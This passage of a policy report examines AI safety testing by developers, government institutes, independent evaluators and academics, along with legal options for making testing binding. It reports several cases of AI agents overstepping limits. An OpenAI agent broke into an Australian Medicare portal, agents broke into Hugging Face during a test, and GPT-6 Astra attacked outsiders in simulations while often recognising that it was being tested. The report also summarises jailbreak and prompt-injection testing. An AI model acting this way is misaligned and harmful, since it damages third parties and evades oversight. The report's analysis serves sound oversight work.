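Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

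AI may still have helped despite this result. When the researchers combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A much larger trial would be more informative but far more expensive.

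The UK institute's study of written instructions gave a more alarming result, but both results can be right, because someone may write a good protocol with AI's help and still contaminate the cells. A government that had only the results of the written test might have overestimated the immediate danger.

The paper came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and by December the models it covered were at least 16 months old. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic alone made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models and about the gap between written answers and practical skill, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether its next model is safe to release.

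The trial is not purely academic research either, because Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it, and the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' industry body, appears to have helped fund it. Registering the plan in advance helps protect such a trial from its funders' influence.

### Protecting researchers who act in good faith

People who test safeguards have to do what most companies' terms of use forbid, such as tricking a model into giving dangerous answers. A company may close their accounts halfway through a study or sue them, and some researchers worry that laws against computer misuse could apply to them. A government institute avoids these problems by signing an agreement with the developer, which a doctoral student usually doesn't have.

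*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, for good-faith research that follows agreed rules for reporting faults. Universities or nonprofits could approve applicants, or researchers could appeal against suspensions, to keep companies from favouring friendly researchers.

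The idea of legally protecting outside AI researchers comes from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report weaknesses responsibly. Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued for similar protection in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford University policy brief.

Developers can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. A good rule would therefore protect researchers only if they avoid harming other users, report serious faults privately before publishing, and leave out details that would help someone build a weapon. The company could still watch their activity and stop an immediate danger.

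A developer's promise binds only the developer, so it could not protect a researcher from prosecution, or from a claim by another company whose systems an AI agent attacked during the study. Legislators would have to address the risk of prosecution. Other companies should probably remain free to bring claims, since they have not agreed to take part in the research.

Legal protection also would not give academics access to unreleased models. It would mainly let more people examine products already in public use.

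### How the four compare

The table describes typical cases. There can be large differences within a column, such as between METR's access at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI.

| | Developers | Institutes | Independent evaluators | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All models and records, at every stage | Voluntary; often early versions with reduced safeguards | From public products to near-employee access, as the developer chooses | Mostly released models; full access to downloadable ones |
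| Incentives | Income from release; fear of lawsuits and lost trust | No product to sell, but political pressure and a need for access | Reputation and continued access; fees in some cases | Publications, grants and careers |
| Secret knowledge | Company secrets | State secrets about weapons and hacking | Company secrets, under contract | Usually none |
| Computing power | Very large | Substantial in the UK; less in the US and Canada | Moderate, often with free use of developers' models | Small |
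| Speed | Can test during training | Days or weeks | Days for a simple test; months for an inside assessment | Usually months or years |
| Openness | Company selects what to publish | Some public methods and results; others secret | Published conclusions, sometimes with redacted evidence | Usually open methods and results |
| Continuity | Lasts while the company supports it | Depends on ministers and public budgets | Depends on donors, contracts and invitations | Often ends with the grant |
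| Accountability | Owners, courts and regulators | Ministers and legislators | Their boards, donors and readers | Universities, ethics committees and peer reviewers |

Developers are best placed to find and correct faults during training, because nobody else sees every version of a model. Government institutes can best judge how much a model would help someone make a weapon or attack a country's infrastructure, when the answer depends on state secrets. An evaluator embedded in a company can best judge whether its safety claims match its internal records. Academics are best placed to study whether the tests measure what people think they measure, and to investigate harms that governments and companies neglect.

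### Does public testing duplicate the others?

Government and independent testing overlap. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported working with the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. It gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as candidates for release. Several of these organisations test models' ability to hack or to work alone for long periods.

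Independent evaluators can also compare rival companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents would act against the companies that use them.

Some repetition is useful because when two teams design different tests and reach the same answer, a mistake in one test is less likely to explain the result. The UK institute and METR each studied how spending more on a test changes the score, and their agreement gives other testers a better reason to change their methods. METR also lists the institute as a partner, so the two can compare findings.

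Outside teams waste effort when several of them spend the few days before a release running nearly the same automated tests. They could agree in advance who will cover which subject, share results that are not secret and replicate only the most important findings. An institute could then leave more of the routine work to others and spend its time on tests that need classified knowledge.

Governments cannot safely leave the rest of the testing to independent evaluators, because a developer can end the evaluators' access to its models. The public also cannot rely on government institutes alone while a government can stop them from publishing, as happened in the United States. For the most serious risks, two outside tests, one by an institute and one by an independent evaluator, are worth paying for even if their results usually agree.

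## What can a smaller country's institute add?

Canada's institute has about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the UK institute's budget, and no known early access to a frontier model, so it cannot do everything the UK institute does. It can still be worth having if it does things that larger institutes do badly, such as judging a model's answers in languages their staff don't speak, or if Canadian ministers need advice from people who work for them.

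### How Canada spends its money

An office in Canada's industry department handles the institute's policy and international work, while the National Research Council and CIFAR's grant holders do the research. Many of the grant holders work at the country's three national AI institutes, Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute. This arrangement let Canada start without hiring a large staff. But a professor with a two-year grant can't easily drop that research to test a model that comes out next week.

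The government promised C$50 million over five years. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that C$27 million of this went to CIFAR. That leaves C$23 million for the department's office and the National Research Council's projects.

In 2025 CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to ten small projects and two research networks. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that each network could receive up to C$700,000 over two or three years. If both got the maximum, the small grants averaged C$100,000.

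CIFAR announced another C$1 million in February 2026 and a little over C$1 million in March, bringing its announced awards to about C$4.4 million, a sixth of its C$27 million. If that money has to last five years, an even pace would be C$5.4 million a year, so CIFAR started slowly, as new research programmes often do. Awards can differ from actual spending, and there appears to be no public total of the whole institute's spending.

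The February money pays for Canada's part in an alignment research programme led by the UK institute, under a partnership the two countries signed in July 2025. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will each get C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. That makes C$660,000 for one year or C$1.32 million for two. The C$1 million in the headline is between these totals, perhaps because it includes computing or assumes that only some projects will continue.

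### What the institute has produced

Most of the output so far is research in progress. One CIFAR project is building a system to help charities and community groups detect disinformation campaigns, and another is studying how companion chatbots can harm vulnerable users. The two networks are working on faked evidence in court and on bias against dialects. The Vector Institute has compared the reliability of 11 leading models. By late 2025 the National Research Council had started 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robots and the risks of AI agents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

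One of the four alignment projects could help every other institute. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying how to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure. A popular chatbot answers far more questions than that in a day, so a fault this rare would still affect people.

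The institute's agreement with Cohere does not give it access to the most capable models, because Cohere makes none of them. The department names no other developer as a partner. *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists evaluating advanced models among the institute's core activities, but there is no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gives Canada a model before release.

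### Canada's guidance on disclosure

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, offers advice to everyone who tests models, including developers. The institute wants evaluators to be as open as they safely can, and to publish at least the following:

| Subject | What evaluators should publish |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Why they ran the test, and which users and situations it represents |
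| Method | What they measured and how, what kinds of questions they used, and what instructions they gave to human or AI markers |
| Model | The exact version, its settings and the prompts |
| Limits | Margins of error, possible mistakes in automated marking, and whether the test is still hard enough to separate good models |
| Conflicts of interest | Their relationship with the model's developer |

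The institute advises evaluators not to publish methods for getting past safeguards or dangerous material such as questions about making weapons. It also advises them to keep a large share of their test questions private, because developers may otherwise train models on the answers. Evaluators can share more with governments and other trusted bodies than with the public, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

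The guidance illustrates margins of error with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its plausible range on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, testers can compare them question by question, which can reveal a real difference even when the ranges overlap.

This advice is sound but not very original, and the institute acknowledges that NIST and the international network of institutes had already published similar recommendations. It also doesn't mention token limits, which can greatly change a hacking score, although they would count as a setting. Two reports that Canadian staff helped write with other countries in 2025 fall short of the advice in one respect, because they hide which model got which score.

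### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. It still has the same ten members. The UK AI Security Institute, which coordinates the network in 2026, says in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that members have refocused on the science of testing.

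The institutes have agreed on some general principles, such as setting a clear purpose, making tests repeatable and considering different languages. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they had just finished their first joint guidance for outside evaluators when they met in Seoul in July 2026. They also divided some unsolved questions among themselves. Canada wrote about disclosure, France about priorities for testers with little money or time, and Singapore about testing whole AI products rather than models alone.

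Members of the network don't share everything, so a small member can't count on seeing the most sensitive results. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network had published three joint tests by October 2026. The latest is from July 2025.

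| Joint test | Leaders | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks | Much better answers in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Two downloadable models in ten languages, plus hacking tests | Safeguards usually somewhat weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) | AI agents in nine languages, plus hacking tests | Agents passed fewer than half the fraud and leak tasks on average |

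### One test in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise is the best evidence that smaller institutes have something to add. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, copyright and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Singapore ran the models in every language. A third AI model then rated each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the ratings.

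Across the languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Answers in most languages were slightly worse than those in English, but on privacy the English answers were worse than those in several other languages. Tricks meant to draw out unacceptable answers were the biggest problem. In Japan's own tests, these tricks worked on one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English, and on the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

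The AI judge was often too lenient. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the annotators found 81 unacceptable, and the judge passed 40 of them. In the other model's matching set, the judge passed 19 of the 30 answers they found unacceptable. Many of the answers it missed, in Japanese and other languages, opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, but this would more likely have led them to agree with it than to disagree. An institute that had no Japanese speakers and relied on the judge would have missed about half or more of the unacceptable answers in these two sets.

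Canada handled Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and its staff found problems that a score would hide:

- One model rarely replied in Cantonese at all. It answered half the prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin.
- In Farsi, a model refused to reveal defence secrets but suggested a messaging app for passing them on. The judge accepted the answer.
- The judge objected to a ballad about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the same story about a man called Caleb.
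- Many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they made no sense.

Annotators from different countries also judged similar answers differently. A French annotator thought that an answer about disabling copyright controls gave usable instructions, while the English annotator did not. Canada's annotator noted that one prompt made no sense as a test of piracy, because T.S. Eliot's poems have been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Even so, the members attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

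The results are rough because the institutes ran the tests only once per language, and some languages, including Canada's three, had only one annotator. The models were also well behind the frontier. Newer ones are probably better at Telugu, but a company that tests mainly in English can't know by how much.

None of the ten languages is Indigenous to Canada. Canada could also test models in Inuktitut or Cree, which larger institutes are unlikely to do if it doesn't.

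### The test of AI agents

In July 2025 the members repeated the exercise with agents, which can use tools such as email or a bank account. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models were given 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, some hid a malicious instruction in a file, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

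The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent could also fail by refusing innocent work or using a tool wrongly. The two AI judges disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office checked that they could run the same tests in the same way, and then each changed different settings. More randomness in a model's answers made one model worse at hacking and didn't affect the other. On the fraud and leak tasks, Korea found that randomness had no significant effect on how safely a model behaved. A setting that matters on one test may therefore not matter on another.

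The joint tests also show how quickly such findings go out of date. Seah and colleagues found that extra tokens stopped helping before an attempt reached one million. A year later, the UK institute found that all ten models in its hacking study were still improving at 50 million tokens. Both results can be right, because the older models tended to get stuck while newer ones keep making progress. A country that had written the 2025 finding into its guidelines would have underestimated the 2026 models.

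### Who runs the tests

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of each member's role and found that Singapore and the UK helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran its own tests in two. Canada and Kenya were the only members with no record of running a model in any of the three. They overlook Canada's work on Telugu, but that was also translation and annotation.

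Canada is rich and has strong AI researchers, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole reason. It may have chosen the language work because its staff were good at it. The published reports also probably describe the lead institutes' work more fully than everyone else's. But an institute that only annotates other people's results learns less about how a test can go wrong, and it can't repeat the test when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

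### Is a small institute worth the money?

Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports complaints that the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The critics are right about general guidance, since countries do not each need their own document on how to report a test. Dividing subjects among the institutes, as the network did in 2026, reduces this duplication. The OECD essay *AI Safety Institutes* suggested such specialisation in 2024.

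Lack of leverage is a harder problem. If the White House could interrupt even the UK institute's access to American models, Canada has little hope of insisting on access of its own. A small institute can still test public products and downloadable models, and Canada could afford to run even the UK institute's long hacking tests on them. Canada's institute could, for example, check the US center's results on Chinese models, or publish when the US center is not allowed to. But to be a check on the larger institutes, Canada would need a team that runs models regularly.

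Skilled staff are scarce, and according to the OECD essay, the UK institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near them. Canada's grants give it access to researchers it could never hire on government pay, but grants are less useful when a minister needs an answer within days.

The strongest argument for a small institute is that somebody has to advise the government on the models it wants to use. A Canadian department that wants to use a model to sort immigration files, for example, needs to know whether foreign tests covered French or Farsi, how the model behaves under Canadian law and whether the developer's claims are believable. A few good people can answer these questions without testing unreleased models. They could work inside an existing cyber security agency or research council, but they need to be full-time experts, and the rest of the government needs to know how to reach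 them.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

An institute can do little about a problem that nobody tells it about, as Australia found in 2026. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

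Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of old agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

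Australia's institute made no difference to how quickly the government found out about the breach. Testing public models before release would not have prevented the breach, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. The institute could have helped only after it learned of the breach, by working out what the agent had done and whether other government websites had similar weaknesses.

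If OpenAI had had a named contact at the institute, the news might have reached senior officials within hours. That would have saved up to nine of the 92 days between the break-in and the day they learned of it. OpenAI was responsible for the other 83 days. It may not have known about the breach for the first 54 or so, and no contact in Canberra could have changed that. An agreement with a deadline for reporting incidents could have removed most of the remaining 29. Australia alone would struggle to get such an agreement from OpenAI, and would have a better chance if the network's ten members asked together.

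## Does government testing change any decisions, and should it carry legal force?

Most of the effects of government testing that outsiders can confirm are fixes to weaknesses the testers found. In September 2025 OpenAI described two weaknesses that the US center had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. Together they let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on sites where the customer was logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The UK institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its protections against biological misuse.

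Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and the company redesigned its safeguards rather than just blocking that jailbreak.

Both companies confirmed the faults themselves, which makes this good evidence. But a developer chooses which repairs to announce, and outsiders don't know how many findings developers rejected or put off.

### Releases that went ahead

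No institute's test is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September 2026 and saw it attack outsiders in simulations. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the institute published its findings weeks later. OpenAI may have strengthened its filters in response, but no such change has been publicly reported.

The institute's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra supported a cyber rating that OpenAI had already chosen, so they did not change the decision. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, but it is unclear whether a government test prompted the request.

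Government testing may lead developers to fix problems quietly before launch, or to test more carefully because they expect outsiders to check. Both effects are plausible, but neither would leave a public trace, and so far they are only claims.

### The letter to the prime minister

The best-documented effect on policy came from a four-page letter. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether it could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

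De Zoete and Burnikell believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

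Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham set out four principles. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

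His office released the letter that afternoon. It also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also offers other countries the institute's help.

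Burnham clearly used the letter, but he had other reasons to act. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The day before the letter, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he told MPs that people in the industry were calling for intervention. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and officials suspected the attackers had used AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

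The letter therefore probably strengthened an announcement that Burnham was already preparing. The institute may have had more influence through earlier conversations, which his office also mentioned.

The letter's main warning could not have come only from tests of finished models, because these tests do not measure how much AI speeds up a company's research. The directors had to judge evidence from several sources. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for having technical experts whom ministers trust than for the value of any particular test.

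Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. He did not announce a law requiring them to accept it. The Budget had already provided £500 million for purposes including cyber defence, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so that money did not come from the letter.

### Does testing without authority give false assurance?

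The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, argued in 2024 that testing without authority can give false assurance and take the place of regulation. A safety institute may find a serious fault and have no way to make the developer fix it. People who hear that government experts tested the model may assume it passed, although the safety institute does not pass or fail models. Ministers can also point to the safety institute when asked why there is no law.

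In April 2026, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, said that nearly all AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", and that the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Regulation at the point of use means, for example, that a medical regulator checks an AI tool that doctors use. It does little to stop a criminal from using a general-purpose model to attack a hospital. Some lawful uses also fall outside any regulator's area, including parts of central government's own work. Computer Weekly reported that lawyers who studied these cases for the Ada Lovelace Institute found that data protection and equality law often failed to protect people or give them an effective remedy.

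The false-assurance argument fits the UK institute's recent publications less well. Its best-known findings of 2026 were about models that attacked outsiders or broke into a well-secured network, and few readers would find them reassuring. Ministers also do not treat testing as sufficient. Narayan has said that countries must strengthen their defences as well (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

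Voluntary testing also has advantages. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, without serving legal notices or waiting for an appeal. Developers that want its help may offer more than a law would require, such as a model's full reasoning and a version without safeguards. If the law forced them to cooperate, they might send only what it listed and have lawyers check every answer.

Voluntary testing does not require agreement on how much risk is too much, because the institute can report that a model broke into a network in 12 of 12 runs and leave others to decide what to do. A regulator that can block a release needs a standard for acceptable risk that it can defend in court.

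But under a voluntary system, the developer alone decides how much risk is acceptable. Developers can also stop giving access without warning, as the UK institute learned when it did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch. A law could guarantee a minimum level of access and still let companies offer more. Aviation rules similarly make reporting compulsory for serious incidents and voluntary for lesser problems.

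### Britain's promised law

In 2024 MPs on the Commons science committee were "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to unreleased models, according to Computer Weekly. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

In January 2025 the government formally agreed with the committee that Britain needed a law specific to AI. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). No such law had followed by June 2026, when a member of the House of Lords asked about "the promised AI Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

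Parliamentary committees have continued to press the government. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinated AI regulation. When another committee asked about the government's approach that month, Narayan (2026) replied more openly than in April, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

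The other committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, held its first hearing on AI safety on 13 October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished by hearing from the institute and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

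### The committee's ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Even a company that gives full access could ignore the result.

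The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework. The cases in the right-hand column are illustrations from elsewhere, mostly from 2026.

| Gap | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet |
| Legal powers to get access to models | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about its research |
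| Controls on internal use, training and containment | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test |
| Evidence of safety before release | GPT-6 Astra went on sale weeks before the institute published its findings |
| Compulsory incident reporting | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | The UK institute could not have blocked GPT-6 Astra |
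| Safeguards for irreversible release | A developer cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded |
| Liability and redress | Developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The former employees who testified in October had already left their companies |

Closing one gap will not always help with another. A right to test models before release would not have revealed the Medicare breach, which involved an internal agent, and compulsory incident reporting would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1.

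The committee says five approaches may be necessary together: targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm could partly solve the problem of thresholds. British employers already have to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, without a law that lists every possible accident. An AI developer would similarly have to show that it took reasonable precautions, although courts might take years to settle what counts as reasonable.

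Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that his four principles echoed many in the committee's report. The two sets overlap on incident reporting and independent checks. But principles alone do not give any British body the power to demand a model or stop a release.

The government would normally reply formally to such a report within two months. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave an early indication of its position in a BBC interview on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him as saying that it was not as simple as passing a law to make the risks disappear. He thought an effective AI law was "not something any one country could pass", according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

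Reynolds was partly responding to Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6. A day earlier, Metreweli had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including those with downloadable weights, before commercial release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds rejected compulsory testing because Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

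### A legal right of access

The smallest legal change would require developers to let the institute test their most capable models before selling them in Britain. The law would have to specify which models it covered, how much time the testers got and whether developers must supply versions with reduced safeguards. A court or regulator could fine a company that refused, or ban it from selling the model there.

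The institute could then publish a critical report without worrying that the developer would withhold its next model. It would still have no power to act on a bad result, so developers would have less reason to resist than under a licensing system. The government would also learn about new dangers in time to prepare.

Reynolds's objection is serious because some models can find weaknesses in computer networks that defenders need to repair. If a developer skipped the British market, hospitals and banks might lose access to such models while foreign criminals still had it. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and Britain can put pressure on them mainly by controlling access to its market. It has more influence over Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

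But Britain's access is already insecure without a law. When the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to the member of the House of Lords who asked about the AI bill. Britain was then investing £1.6 billion in its own AI industry, less than a thousandth of the £2 trillion that Metreweli says the world spends on AI each year. Britain is therefore unlikely to replace American models soon.

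A British right of access could not override an American ban on sharing a model. Parliament could allow a delay in such cases and require the developer to tell the institute about the restriction, but the institute still would not have the model.

### A separate regulator with power to halt releases

A regulator could go further and order a developer to delay a release, restrict who gets the model or fix a fault before releasing it. The institute could test the model and report its findings, while the regulator decided how to respond and defended that decision in court.

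There are good reasons to keep the two bodies separate. Developers may speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish them, and an institute that helps companies design safeguards should not rule on whether its own advice worked. The British government separates air accident investigators from the aviation regulator for similar reasons. As the committee argues, how much risk to accept is also a political question that technical staff should not settle.

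Separating the institute from the regulator also has drawbacks. The regulator would need its own experts to understand the institute's work, and such experts are scarce. If the institute had to pass everything on, developers might be just as guarded with it as with the regulator. Clear rules about which findings it must share would reduce this problem but could not remove it.

GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it could be to decide whether to halt a release. The attacks it carried out in simulations were worrying, but it usually recognised that it was in a simulation, and it was tested without OpenAI's filters. A regulator might reasonably have asked for tests with the filters on before allowing the launch, but the simulations alone would have been a weak basis for a permanent ban.

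A British order would also apply only to sales in Britain. A criminal abroad could still use the model to attack a British company, and if the weights had been published, anyone could download them from a foreign website. Against these threats, a right of access that gives Britain early warning may help more than a power to stop local sales. A national ban is more useful when the likely victims are the product's own customers.

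### What the EU can already do

The European Union has gone furthest towards giving testing legal force. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

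The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to check compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

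The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need its approval before they launch. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, so it is less useful for checking a model that a company uses only internally. The enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

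The EU's experience only partly supports Reynolds. American developers still sell their main models there, although Meta withheld a Llama model in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a company might be more willing to leave the British market.

### The auditors under the White House Accord

The United States has chosen a voluntary arrangement with private auditors. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

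Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before those standards exist. An audit of controls also differs from a test of a model, because an auditor might confirm that a company followed its procedure for assessing cyber risk without finding out whether the procedure was any good.

Evaluators such as METR could do some of this work, and their access to company records would help. But the companies will hire their own auditors. Public companies also hire the auditors of their accounts, but the law requires those audits and can penalize an auditor who approves false accounts, while a voluntary accord creates no such duties.

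| Design | What it requires | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Whatever the developer agrees to | Nobody | The developer can withdraw |
| Legal right of access | Access for the institute before sale in the country | Courts or a regulator | Does not require anyone to act on the results |
| Separate regulator | Compliance with orders to fix, delay or restrict a model | The regulator, subject to appeal | Needs defensible risk thresholds |
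| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, incident reports and access on demand | The European Commission | No approval before release |
| White House Accord | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | No regulator; relies on companies' commitments | Companies hire their own auditors |

### Delay, cost and conflicting rules

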